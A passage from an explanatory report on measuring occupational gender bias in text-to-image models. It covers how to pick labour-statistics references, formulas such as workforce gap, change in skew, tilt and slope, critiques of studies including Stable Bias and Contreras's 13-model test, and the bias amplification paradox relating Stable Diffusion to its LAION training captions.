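(2,341 × 36.2 + 1,392 × 86.4) / (2,341 + 1,392) = 54.9% women

and a gap of −9.9 points. The pooled figure looks like a sensible compromise, but it describes neither job.

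Gupta and Brown discuss this ambiguity. They put janitors at about 29% women and housekeeping cleaners at about 89%, and used 46% as a weighted average. That average requires about 2.5 janitors for every housekeeping cleaner, while the 2025 table has about 1.7. The four models they tested showed women in only 8% to 20% of images of cleaners, so the gap is negative with either category as the reference, but its size depends on which is used. For a model with 20% women, the gap is −16 points against the 2025 figure for janitors and −66 points against the figure for housekeeping cleaners.

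A prompt for a "scientist" doesn't specify a field, and the share of women differs between fields. A model that shows women in 30% of its images is 19 points below the broad science group but only 1 point below chemists. The broad group also includes many technicians, whom few people would call scientists, but this affects the comparison much less than the choice of field does. Removing the three technician categories that have published percentages lowers the group's share of women only from 49.4% to 47.7%.

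The survey has no category for babysitters, so Gupta and Brown used the closest one, childcare workers, which also includes people who work in daycare centres. The survey also excludes babysitters under 16. The mismatch is probably harmless, because nearly all childcare workers are women and there is little reason to think babysitters are very different.

"Painter" may be the hardest of these prompts to compare with labour statistics. In the template test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the "at work" wording produced far fewer female painters than the face wording, possibly because it produced more house painters and fewer artists. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the wording changed the occupation in the pictures as well as the gender split, and no single workforce share fits both templates.

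Sorting the images by the task they show can help, but it can also separate them by gender. If a model draws male cleaners mopping offices and female cleaners making hotel beds, sorting would produce a set of male janitors and a set of female housekeepers. Each set would then be compared with its own reference, even though the model generated the task and the gender together. A more specific prompt, such as "a janitor" or "a hotel housekeeper", avoids this. If the study has to use a vague word such as "cleaner", it should report the gap for each plausible category.

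Before collecting any images for their image search study, Kay and colleagues set rules for matching job categories to search terms. They dropped categories that combine several jobs, such as "musicians, singers, and related workers", and categories with no obvious search term. They also dropped jobs that people usually describe with gendered words, such as "tailor" and "seamstress". When a category needed interpretation, such as changing "police and sheriff's patrol officers" to "police officer", all three authors had to agree on the term.

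Strict rules like these could leave an unrepresentative list, for example if the ambiguous jobs they excluded were mostly female. Kay and colleagues therefore compared their final 45 occupations with all 535 in the official data and found a similar spread of workforce gender shares. This check is worth copying and would be easy to do in most image generator studies.

### Choosing the country and the year

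A prompt for "a surgeon" doesn't name a country, so researchers have to choose which country's labour statistics to use. Naik and Nushi acknowledge that their reference represents only the United States. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compare five models, including Midjourney v6.1 and FLUX.1-dev, with statistics from the German Federal Employment Agency. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) tests two image generators in English and German and gives workforce figures for both countries.

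The best choice of country for the labour statistics depends on the claim. A study of whether a model would mislead German schoolchildren about German jobs needs German figures, even if the model's developer is American. For a claim about users worldwide, the range of gaps across several countries would be more informative than the gap for one. Researchers should choose the countries before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to pick the one with the most striking gap.

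Broad occupational groups can make countries easier to compare but lose a lot of detail. The English and German study puts women at about 34% of the US workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In the 2025 table, women make up 19.3% of architecture and engineering occupations and 49.4% of science occupations. A model could generate far too many female engineers and far too few female scientists and still match the overall figure.

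The newest annual table is the natural choice for a claim about today's workforce, although the 2025 averages cover only 11 months because the federal government shutdown prevented the October survey. A bigger problem for comparisons over longer periods is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a new occupational classification in January 2020, so figures from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

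A study of several model generations should compare them all with labour statistics from the same year. Otherwise, a model could appear to become more biased when only the workforce figure has changed. Firefighters were 8% women in Gupta and Brown's 2023 data and 5.1% in the 2025 table. A model that always generates 5% women for firefighters would have a gap of −3 points with the older figure and almost none with the newer one.

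### When the majority changes

The workforce gap doesn't measure whether the images are more lopsided than the workforce. For that, researchers can use the change in skew:

change in skew = |g − 50| − |w − 50|.

A positive result means the images are further from an even split than the workforce is. The table applies both formulas to two cases from Gupta and Brown (engineers and social workers) and to two invented results for social workers.

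| Occupation | Workforce share | Generated share | Workforce gap | Change in skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 16% | 4% | −12 | +12 |
| Social worker | 82% | 22% | −60 | −4 |
| Social worker, invented | 82% | 70% | −12 | −12 |
| Social worker, invented | 82% | 94% | +12 | +12 |

For engineers, the two formulas describe the same thing. The workforce is 34 percentage points from parity and the images are 46 points from it, so the images underrepresent women and make a mostly male job look even more male.

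Women make up 82% of social workers but only 22% of the people in the generated images, so the workforce is 32 points above parity and the images are 28 points below it. The images are therefore slightly less skewed than the workforce, even though they show a mostly female profession as mostly male. (Gupta and Brown give the difference between the two shares as −62 points, but 22 − 82 is −60.) A researcher who reported only the change in skew would record a small improvement and miss one of the largest errors in the study.

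As long as women or men form the majority in both the workforce and the images, the change in skew has the same size as the workforce gap. The signs are opposite for mostly male jobs and equal for mostly female ones. If a mostly female workforce becomes mostly male in the images, the formula becomes

change in skew = (50 − g) − (w − 50) = 100 − g − w.

The change in skew is zero whenever g = 100 − w. For example, if w is 82%, a model that drew 18% female social workers would score 0, because 18% and 82% are equally far from 50%.

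Papers also use "amplification" both for a gap between the generated and workforce shares and for an increase in skew. Gupta and Brown call the first the "amplification gap", so their largest example of amplification is a case where the images are less skewed than the workforce. "Reversal" would be a better word for that case. A study can avoid the confusion by reporting the signed gap, the change in skew and the number of occupations where the majority gender changed.

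### A general tilt or exaggerated majorities

Studies often average the workforce gap over all their occupations. The average of the differences is the same as the difference between the averages:

mean gap = mean generated share − mean workforce share.

The 20 workforce shares in Gupta and Brown's study average 50.35%. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew 29.9% women overall, so its mean gap should be 29.9 − 50.35 = −20.45 points, and the paper reports −20.4. For a fixed list of occupations, the mean gap therefore adds no information to the overall share of women. It would stay the same even if the workforce shares were shuffled among the occupations, so that surgeons were compared with the figure for nurses.

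A mean gap therefore cannot distinguish between two kinds of bias. A model might draw too few women in every job, or it might exaggerate the majority in each job, drawing too few women in mostly male jobs and too many in mostly female ones. Suppose a study tests three invented models on four jobs with 20%, 30%, 40% and 80% women.

| Model | Generated shares | Mean gap | Mean distance from workforce | Slope | Correlation |
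|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tilt | 10, 20, 30, 70 | −10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exaggeration | 0, 10, 20, 100 | −10 | 20 | 1.72 | 0.99 |
| Weakened differences | 44, 46, 48, 56 | +6 | 18 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The first two models have the same mean gap of −10 points. The exaggerating model's mean is negative only because three of the four jobs are mostly male. With a balanced list of 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%, the same 20-point exaggeration would give generated shares of 0%, 10%, 90% and 100% and a mean gap of zero.

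A scatter plot can distinguish a general tilt towards men from exaggeration of existing imbalances. Each point is an occupation, with women's share of the workforce (w) on the horizontal axis and their share of the generated images (g) on the vertical axis. An accurate model's points lie on the diagonal, where g = w. A general tilt towards men moves all the points below the diagonal. Exaggeration makes the pattern steeper, with mostly male jobs below the diagonal and mostly female jobs above it. If a model shows social workers, who are mostly women, as mostly men, their point appears in the lower right corner.

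A straight line through the points turns this into two numbers:

g − 50 = T + S × (w − 50).

T, the tilt, measures how far the line is from parity for a job with equal numbers of women and men. S is the slope, and a slope above 1 indicates exaggeration. Kay and colleagues separated the two effects similarly and called them "systematic under-representation" and "stereotype exaggeration". Their figure of about 45% for a job with 50% women corresponds to a tilt of about −5 points.

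The line is only an approximation. For the exaggerating model in the table, it gives a tilt of −4.6 points, although that model has no general preference for men. The error arises because the model's shares jump at 50%, which a straight line cannot follow. Shares also cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a job with 4% women has almost no room for exaggeration. An S-shaped curve handles these limits better:

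log(g / (100 − g)) = k + S × log(w / (100 − w)).

With k = 0 and S = 2, an occupation whose workforce is 20% women is shown as 5.9% women in the images, one at 50% stays at 50%, and one at 80% rises to 94.1%. A general tilt changes k. If it halves the odds of drawing a woman and S = 1, the same three occupations are shown as 11.1%, 33.3% and 66.7% women. When the images for some occupations contain no women, the log-odds for those occupations are undefined, so the researcher should fit the curve to the counts of women and men with logistic regression.

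Labelling errors affect both the slope and the tilt of the straight line. With the error rates measured for plain CLIP in the test of seven labelling tools, a perfectly accurate image model would get a slope of 0.88 and a tilt of −3.6 points. Uncorrected labels can therefore hide mild exaggeration and create an apparent tilt towards men, so labelling errors should be corrected before the shares are plotted.

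### What a high correlation shows

Some researchers summarise the plot with a correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, but not whether that line is the diagonal. All three models in the table have correlations of 0.99 or 1.00, but one draws too few women in every job, one exaggerates the differences between jobs and one nearly erases them. A high correlation shows that a model tends to draw more women in jobs that have more women. The model could still exaggerate the differences between jobs, understate them or reproduce them accurately.

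Measuring accuracy requires a distance, such as the average of |g − w|, which is 10, 20 and 18 points for the three models. Naik and Nushi found that only eight of their 43 occupations came within 5 percentage points of the labour statistics for DALL-E 2, and only seven for Stable Diffusion. This count is easy to understand, but a perfect score is unrealistic even for an accurate model. With 100 images per occupation, such a model would miss the 5-point band about 27% of the time for a job with 50% women.

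Correlations also depend on the list of occupations. Suppose a model's generated shares differ from the workforce shares by random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the workforce shares have a standard deviation of 30 points, as in a list with many nurses and builders at the extremes, the correlation is about

30 / √(30² + 15²) = 0.89.

If the list contains only fairly balanced jobs, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the same errors give a correlation of 0.47. A researcher could therefore raise the correlation by adding construction workers and preschool teachers to the list, even if the model's accuracy on the other jobs stayed the same.

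## What comparisons with the workforce have found

Image generators usually underrepresent women relative to the workforce in jobs that are mostly male or fairly balanced. For mostly female jobs, some researchers found that the images exaggerated the female majority, while others found that the images understated it. These findings probably differ partly because the researchers worded their prompts, chose their occupations and summarised their results differently.

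### Early results for Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

The first comparisons tested models from 2022, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest, although later papers still cite them as evidence of amplification. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), the study from Stanford's 2023 policy brief, tested ten occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that all asked for a photo of a face. Every flight attendant, nurse and housekeeper in the images counted as female.

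The paper calls all three results "total amplification", but the increases over the workforce differ a lot:

| Job | Women in the 2021 workforce | Women in the images | Workforce gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight attendant | 64.6% | 100% | +35.4 points |
| Registered nurse | 86.7% | 100% | +13.3 points |
| Maid or housekeeping cleaner | 88.7% | 100% | +11.3 points |

The paper describes women as "a slight majority" of flight attendants. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics table for that year, their share was almost two thirds, so the gap between the generated images and the workforce is smaller than the description suggests, though still far larger than the survey's likely error. In nursing and housekeeping, women's share was already so high that even a model that drew only women could not exaggerate it by much.

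Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP to label the images. They averaged CLIP's vectors for photographs of 75 women and 75 men who had stated their gender, then labelled each generated image with the gender whose average was closer to the image's vector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses CLIP to encode its prompts, so a link in CLIP between flight attendants and women could affect both the pictures and the labels. Prompting for faces reduces this risk because less of the uniform is visible.

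The team picked some of the ten jobs because their workforces were already imbalanced, and the paper aims to present striking examples. Its results show that a neutral prompt can produce a set of images showing only one gender, but not how often this happens across occupations.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 on a much longer list of 146 occupations. To avoid assigning a gender to each figure, they measured the images in two indirect ways. First, they used a captioning program to describe every image and counted how often the captions mentioned women or men. Nearly 98% of the captions used a gendered word. Among these, women made up 38.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33.5% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20.0% for DALL-E 2, compared with 47.0% in the workforce.

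For the second method, they generated 2,040 images from prompts that named a gender or an ethnicity, and sorted them into 24 clusters of similar-looking images. They then matched each occupation image to a cluster and counted the images in clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms. The table divides the occupations into fifths by the share of women in the workforce. All figures are percentages.

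| Occupations | Workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most male fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most female fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

These figures only approximate the shares of women, because some of the clusters also contain many images from prompts for non-binary people. The columns for the three models average about 39%, 34% and 18%, close to the results from the captions. The two methods rely on different programs, so a quirk of one program is unlikely to explain the shortage of women.

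The main pattern, in the previous section's terms, is a general tilt towards men. A straight line through the five groups has a tilt of about −9 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4, −14 for Stable Diffusion 2 and −31 for DALL-E 2. The slopes are 0.94, 0.88 and 0.64, all below 1, so none of the lines indicates exaggeration on both sides. DALL-E 2's slope is low partly because its share of women in mostly male jobs could hardly fall any further. Even in the most female fifth of jobs, all three models showed a smaller share of women than the workforce has.

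The DALL-E 2 result seems to conflict with the earlier study by Bianchi and colleagues, who saw a range of masculine and feminine features when they gave DALL-E occupation prompts and credited OpenAI's safeguards. However, they give no counts. Luccioni and colleagues used the model through its API and could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts, so the two teams may in effect have tested different systems.

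Naik and Nushi had three online workers label each image, with 50 images per occupation. Across 43 occupations, the gender shares in the generated images correlated with those in the workforce at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. Despite these high correlations, few occupations had generated shares close to the labour statistics.

Some errors run against the stereotype. Compared with the workforce, Stable Diffusion showed too many women as pilots and police officers, and too few as telemarketers. The pilot result also conflicts with Bianchi and colleagues' claim that the same family of models skewed pilots towards men. One team prompted for "a photo of a pilot" and the other for a photo of a pilot's face, which may explain the difference.

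Naik and Nushi also asked DALL-E 2 for "a portrait of" each worker but Stable Diffusion for "a photo of" each worker, because these wordings gave the best pictures. In the four-template test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the portrait wording usually produced the fewest women. If the wording had the same effect on DALL-E 2, some of the difference between the two models comes from the prompts.

### Five open models and 365 occupations

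Girrbach and colleagues compared images from five newer open models with 2023 US labour statistics. Their 3,217 neutral prompts covered 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Each model generated 200 images per prompt, 40 for each of five openings: "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague". "An individual" produced slightly more men and "a person" slightly more women, but no opening changed the overall results much.

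Of the 575 occupations, 365 had a published percentage of women. The team recorded whether the majority gender's share was higher in the images than in the workforce ("amplified") or lower ("reduced"). The paper gives the results as percentages of all 365 occupations, which convert to counts of 187 mostly male and 178 mostly female occupations. The table instead gives percentages within each of those two groups.

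| Model | Male majority amplified | Male majority reduced | Female majority amplified | Female majority reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 161 (86%) | 26 (14%) | 108 (61%) | 70 (39%) |
| Flux-Schnell | 165 (88%) | 22 (12%) | 113 (63%) | 65 (37%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 159 (85%) | 28 (15%) | 94 (53%) | 84 (47%) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 148 (79%) | 39 (21%) | 75 (42%) | 103 (58%) |
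| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 153 (82%) | 34 (18%) | 73 (41%) | 105 (59%) |

All five models exaggerated most male majorities. The two Flux models also exaggerated most female majorities, while the two medium-sized Stable Diffusion models reduced more of them than they exaggerated. The paper says this is true of Stable Diffusion models in general, but its figures show that 3.5 Large exaggerated slightly more female majorities than it reduced.

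These counts should be compared with about 50%, because an accurate model's results would be slightly above the workforce share for some jobs and slightly below it for others. If the occupations were independent, an accurate model would produce between about 76 and 102 amplified female majorities out of 178 by chance. The 94 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is well inside that range, and the 75 and 73 for the medium models are just below it. The counts for male majorities are far too high to be explained by chance.

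The counts also don't reflect the size of each change. A rise from 51% to 52% men and a rise from 51% to 100% each count as one amplified majority.

"Reduced" can be misleading too, because it includes reversals. About 40% of US dentists are women, so dentistry counts as mostly male. Three of the five models generated images of dentists in which at least 70% were women. The method counts this as a reduced male majority because the male share fell, even though the images are at least 20 points from parity and the workforce is only 10. Similarly, if a job is 60% women and a model showed only men, the method would count it as a reduced female majority. Such cases could account for some of the Stable Diffusion models' apparent moderation.

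The difference between the Flux and Stable Diffusion models is hard to attribute to their training because their prompts and settings also differed. The researchers added "a high-quality picture of" only to the Stable Diffusion prompts, and the guidance scale ranged from 0 for Flux-Schnell to 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They used the settings that the developers recommended, which is sensible for a study of typical output. They saw no sign that larger models were less biased.

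### Activities, places and objects

Occupations produced the most extreme results in the study. For most occupations, the models generated almost only men. Averaged over the five models, women appeared in about 96% of images for nursing jobs but only about 1% for construction, woodworking and rail jobs. For objects, the share of women roughly followed a bell curve peaking near 40%, and few objects produced only one gender. A study limited to occupations would therefore exaggerate the overall gender imbalance in these models' images.

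The table shows some of the most one-sided groups of prompts outside occupations, with the average percentage of women.

| Type of prompt | Mostly women | Mostly men |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care (88), crafts (85), shopping (83) | Football (2), car maintenance (8), gaming (9) |
| Places | Schools (68), childcare (60) | Car-related places (7), shipping (10) |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear (83), jewellery (77) | Metal objects (21), vehicles (26) |

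Places leaned strongly towards men. Only schools, student housing and childcare consistently leaned towards women, and none reached the 70% the researchers required to call a group female-dominated.

Some prompts weren't fully neutral. One group of activities mentioned a son, and its images showed about 98% men. The word "son" probably explains this more than a stereotype about parents does.

The researchers also looked at housework and paid work. Women appeared in 68% of images of laundry and 66% of images of washing dishes, but only 15% of images of mowing the lawn. They appeared in 34% of images of regular work and 24% of images in a group about money, including worrying about money. Images of job interviews (41%) and job applications (46%) were closer to even.

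Girrbach and colleagues had no official statistics on housework, so they compared their results with older research on who does which chores. In that research, making the bed is a shared chore, but 65% of the images showed women. Watering the lawn is a male chore, but the images were nearly balanced, at 46% women. The researchers suspect that the models amplify real differences here, as they do for occupations. Time-use surveys, which record how people spend their day, could test this for housework, but a reference for the prompt "a person and a pillow" would be much harder to find.

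### Thirteen commercial models in 2025

Contreras tested 13 commercial models with 75 prompts, each describing a person at work. The prompts covered 25 jobs stereotyped as male, 25 stereotyped as female and 25 without a strong stereotype. The scoring program recorded whether the image showed a man, so the table gives percentages of men.

| Model | Male-stereotyped jobs | Neutral jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs |
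|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81.1 | 49.8 | 17.0 |
| All 13 models | 93.0 | 68.3 | 22.5 |
| Recraft V3 | 100 | 96 | 24 |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 100 | 84 | 24 |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] and its Ultra version (each) | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| Wan 2.2 Flash (Alibaba) | 100 | 80 | 32 |
| Wan 2.2 Plus (Alibaba) | 92 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96 | 88 | 16 |
| Imagen 4 and Imagen 4 Ultra (Google, each) | 96 | 44 | 16 |
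| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96 | 40 | 4 |
| Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | 88 | 60 | 24 |
| Titan Image Generator v2 (Amazon) | 75 | 60 | 20 |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64 | 44 | 37.5 |

On average, the images showed a higher percentage of men than the workforce has in all three groups of jobs. The difference was 11.9 percentage points for male-stereotyped jobs, 18.5 for neutral jobs and 5.5 for female-stereotyped jobs, so the images exaggerated male majorities and slightly reduced female ones.

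The paper describes the last result incorrectly. It says that in female-stereotyped jobs the models produced 5.61 points fewer men than the workforce has, but men made up 22.5% of the images and 17.0% of the workforce. The −5.61 makes sense as a change in skew, since the images were that much closer to parity than the workforce. The difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.15). The abstract's claim that the models amplify occupational stereotypes holds only for the male-stereotyped half of the list.

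The individual models follow the same pattern. In male-stereotyped jobs, 11 of the 13 models showed a higher share of men than the workforce has. In female-stereotyped jobs, only four showed a lower share of men than the workforce has, three of them by just one percentage point, so only Gen-4 clearly exaggerated the imbalance in both groups of jobs.

The models differ most on the neutral jobs. Recraft V3 drew 96% men for these jobs, while four models drew slightly fewer men than women. The average of 68.3% therefore doesn't reflect a default shared by all commercial models.

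Contreras also calculates a combined amplification score, which averages the percentage change in distance from parity for the two stereotyped groups. Recraft V3's score of about +20% is the average of a 61% increase for male-stereotyped jobs and a 21% decrease for female-stereotyped ones. The score excludes the neutral jobs, where this model was the most lopsided of all.

The share of men in the generated images and the share in the workforce correlated at 0.87 across all the jobs on the list. The correlation was only 0.39 within male-stereotyped jobs, 0.45 within female-stereotyped jobs and 0.55 within neutral jobs. The overall figure is high largely because the list includes jobs chosen from both extremes. Each job also had at most 13 images, one from each model, so chance weakens the correlations within groups.

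The small samples limit the conclusions the study can support about any single model. Each image changes a model's result for a group by 4 percentage points. Nova Canvas's result of 64% men has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 80%, which only just excludes the workforce figure. Titan refused nine of the 25 male-stereotyped prompts, mostly ones about authority figures, so its 75% comes from 12 men in 16 images. If the nine missing images had all shown men, its share of men would have been 84%, and it would have exaggerated the male majority instead of reducing it.

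The workforce figures are another weak point. Contreras asked four language models to find the percentage of men in each job and took the median of their answers. The answers were usually within a few points of each other, but models that draw on the same web pages can make the same mistake. Such errors could explain the 5.5-point difference for female-stereotyped jobs, though not the broad differences between the three groups, which are too large.

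The author works for Aymara, a company that sells AI evaluations, and the company's software wrote the prompts and scored the images. One person checked 140 of the labels and agreed with 96.4% of them. The prompts are harder to check because Aymara keeps most of them private. The software had instructions to depict "stereotypically male-dominated" professions without implying gender, and to add a setting or a task. Some of those details might still suggest a man, because small changes of scene shifted the gender balance considerably in the automated prompt search.

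### Newer models

Although *BiasIG* was published in 2026, it tests eight open models that all date from before 2025. It reports a fairly balanced split between the sexes for every model except Stable Diffusion 1.5. This seems to contradict Hammad and Sowah, who tested two of the same models, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, and got only men for chief executives, pilots and scientists. Both results could be correct if skews towards men in some jobs and towards women in others partly cancelled out in the benchmark's overall score.

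DALL-E 3's skew toward women in Hammad and Sowah's test extended to those three jobs. By contrast, women made up 14% of the results in OpenAI's own test of individuals. Prompt rewriting might explain the difference if it affected only one of the tests.

The results for commercial models are already out of date, since GPT Image 1 is no longer available and the Imagen 4 versions in the 2025 test were previews. None of these studies compares the image models that OpenAI and Google offer in December 2026 with the workforce. Balestri found a strong bias toward women in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, but the bare prompts didn't name any jobs, so the result doesn't show whether the bias extends to occupations. If it does, the model would show too many women in most jobs, the reverse of the usual finding.

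### Why the results for mostly female jobs differ

The shortage of women in images of mostly male jobs appears with several kinds of labelling and in both open and commercial models. Gupta and Brown also found too few women overall in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But in the hospital portraits by Vandewiele and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev drew paramedics and surgeons mostly as women, although both jobs are mostly male in the United States. The Flux model in the 365-occupation study instead exaggerated most male majorities. The portrait prompts were worded differently, so even the most consistent finding depends partly on the prompt.

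Prompt wording could also explain part of the disagreement about mostly female jobs. Bianchi and colleagues asked for faces and got only women for three such jobs. Luccioni and colleagues tested the same version of Stable Diffusion with "photo portrait" and found slightly fewer women than in the workforce for the fifth of jobs with the highest share of women. This fits the effect of portrait wording in the four-template test. Bianchi's team tried a few other wordings and reported similar results, but they don't list "portrait" among them.

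The summary measure matters as well. Suppose ten jobs each have 87% women, and a model draws only women for eight of them but 20% women for the other two. The average generated share is

(8 × 100 + 2 × 20) / 10 = 84%.

The images show slightly too few women on average, even though the model exaggerates the female majority in eight out of ten mostly female jobs. A similar pattern may explain the early results for Stable Diffusion, because the average for each fifth of jobs could combine jobs shown with only women and jobs with far too few. Luccioni and colleagues reported that captions for clerks and data entry keyers mentioned women over 50 percentage points less often than the workforce figures would predict. Likewise, the count of amplified majorities for the five open models and the averages for the 13 commercial ones measure different things, so a model could exaggerate most female majorities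 and still draw too few women in mostly female jobs on average.

The choice of jobs affects both measures. A list of nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants contains the jobs people most readily associate with women. A list of every mostly female occupation also includes jobs with weaker stereotypes, where a model's general tendency to depict men has more effect.

Because of these differences, the studies also can't show whether newer models are more or less biased. Women's share of the images was about 9 percentage points below their share of the workforce for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2023, and about 12 points below for the commercial models in 2025, but the prompts, jobs and labels also changed. To measure a change in bias, researchers have to give the old and new models the same prompts and label the images in the same way.

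## Testing whether a model amplifies its training data

If a model's images of engineers include a smaller share of women than the real workforce does, the model may simply be reproducing its training images. To find out whether it makes the imbalance worse, researchers have to compare its output with those training images. Comparisons with the workforce, such as Gupta and Brown's "amplification gap", cannot show this. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) points out that the answer affects what developers should fix. They should work on the training data if the model only copies an imbalance, and also look at how they train the model and generate images if it adds to the imbalance.

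### The original measure

The measure comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a study of programs that label photographs. One program identified the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in its training photographs but 84% of the cooks it identified in new photographs, an amplification of 17 percentage points.

For each activity, Zhao and colleagues identified the majority gender in the training data and subtracted its share there from its share in the program's labels. The difference averaged 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, although fewer than half of the activities became more lopsided. For activities where one gender made up more than 70% of the training data, the average was 7.2 points.

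Seshadri and colleagues adapted the measure to image generators. They used the change in skew, with the training share t as the reference:

|g − 50| − |t − 50|.

For cooking, this is |84 − 50| − |67 − 50| = 34 − 17 = 17 points, the same as before. The two versions give the same result as long as the majority gender doesn't change.

A labelling program can amplify an imbalance by choosing the more likely label whenever an image is unclear. Suppose 67 of 100 cooks are women, and the cook's gender is hard to see in half of the photographs. A program that labels the clear half correctly and labels the rest "woman" will report about 84% women. An image generator draws a new sample for each seed, so it doesn't have to produce the most likely gender every time. If it has learned its training data well, it should show women about as often as the data does. Seshadri and colleagues therefore describe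 amplification in image generators as a paradox.

Zhao and colleagues also assumed that the new photographs came from the same distribution as the training photographs, so any change in the gender split would come from the program. For a text-to-image model, the equivalent assumption is that the prompts resemble the training captions. If they don't, a change in the gender split may come from the difference in wording. Researchers have proposed other amplification measures since 2017, but many work only for classification, according to *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025).

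### The apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion

Seshadri and colleagues released their study in 2023 and published the final version in 2024. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Both models were trained on the English part of LAION-5B, a public list of web images with captions. That part contains 2.3 billion image-caption pairs.

For each of 62 occupations, the team randomly chose 500 captions that contained the job title and downloaded the matching images. They used the same face detector and CLIP program to label these images and the ones generated from their four templates. Seven people also labelled 200 of the training and generated images, and CLIP's labels matched the majority's on 98% of them.

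Women made up 23.0% of the training images for "programmer" but only 0.2% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from the face template. The change in skew is

|0.2 − 50| − |23.0 − 50| = 49.8 − 27.0 = +22.8 points.

For nurses, the share of women rose from 88.8% in the training data to 100% in the generated images, a difference of 11.2 points. Averaged over occupations and templates, amplification was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5. By this simple comparison, both models considerably amplified the gender bias in their training data.

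### Captions that mention gender

The prompts never mentioned gender, but on average 59.5% of the training captions did. For example, women made up 25% of all the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, which looks like amplification of 15 percentage points. But women also made up 10% of the training images of engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, so there is no amplification relative to those images.

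The 2023 version by Seshadri and colleagues gives the missing figure, which is 40% women where the caption does mention gender. For the three percentages to fit together, about half of the captions must mention gender. With 1,000 images, the numbers would be:

| Captions for engineers | Images | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention gender | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Don't mention gender | 500 | 50 | 10% |
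| All | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

In this example, captions mention gender for 200 of the 250 women (80%) but for only 300 of the 750 men (40%). A likely reason is that people mention what they find unusual. Someone who assumes that engineers are men may write "female engineer" for a woman and just "engineer" for a man. "Engineer" alone then appears mostly with pictures of men, and a model that learns this pattern accurately will draw mostly men when a prompt doesn't mention gender.

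The team found the same pattern for mechanics, where captions mentioned gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men. Across occupations, captions were less likely to mention a woman's gender in jobs where the training images showed more women (a correlation of −0.458). When the team compared the generated images only with training images whose captions didn't mention gender, the average amplification fell from 12.57 to 8.66 points.

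The title *The Bias Amplification Paradox* alludes to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Here the amplification appears in the combined data but disappears among captions that resemble the prompts. The combined figure of 25% is an average of 40% for captions that mention gender and 10% for captions that don't, weighted by how common each kind is. A neutral prompt is comparable only to the second kind.

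The study's full results for engineers are less tidy than the example. Women appeared in 20.6% of the training images. With the face template, they appeared in 10.6% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, close to the example, but in only 2.6% of those from version 1.4. Even compared with the 10% in the example, 2.6% would leave 7.4 points of amplification. With the other three templates, women appeared in at most 1.6% of the images from either version. Caption wording therefore explains only part of the skew for engineers in most of these tests.

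The filter also removes captions that name a person without commenting on their gender. It counts first names as mentions of gender, so it drops a caption such as "U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (D-NY)". The remaining images may include fewer news pictures and more stock photographs of anonymous people, which could also change the gender balance.

### Captions that resemble the prompts

Captions and prompts can also use the same word for different jobs. Randomly chosen captions for "president" referred to people such as the head of a business association and a basketball team's president of operations. For the prompt "a photo of the face of a president", the model generated images of a country's leader, often an American one. Comparing the training images with the generated images therefore mixes a difference in gender with a difference in occupation.

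To reduce this mismatch, the team used a program that turns sentences into vectors and selected the 500 captions whose vectors were closest to each prompt's. For "president", these included "Official Portrait of President Ronald Reagan". The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The table shows the amplification in percentage points for each selection of captions. The first five columns of numbers are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

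| Training captions | Face | Portrait | Smiling | At work | Average | Average, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that contain the job title | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Without gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar and without gender | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 | 3.59 |

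(The four values in the last row for version 1.4 actually average 4.24, so the published 4.35 may contain a small error.)

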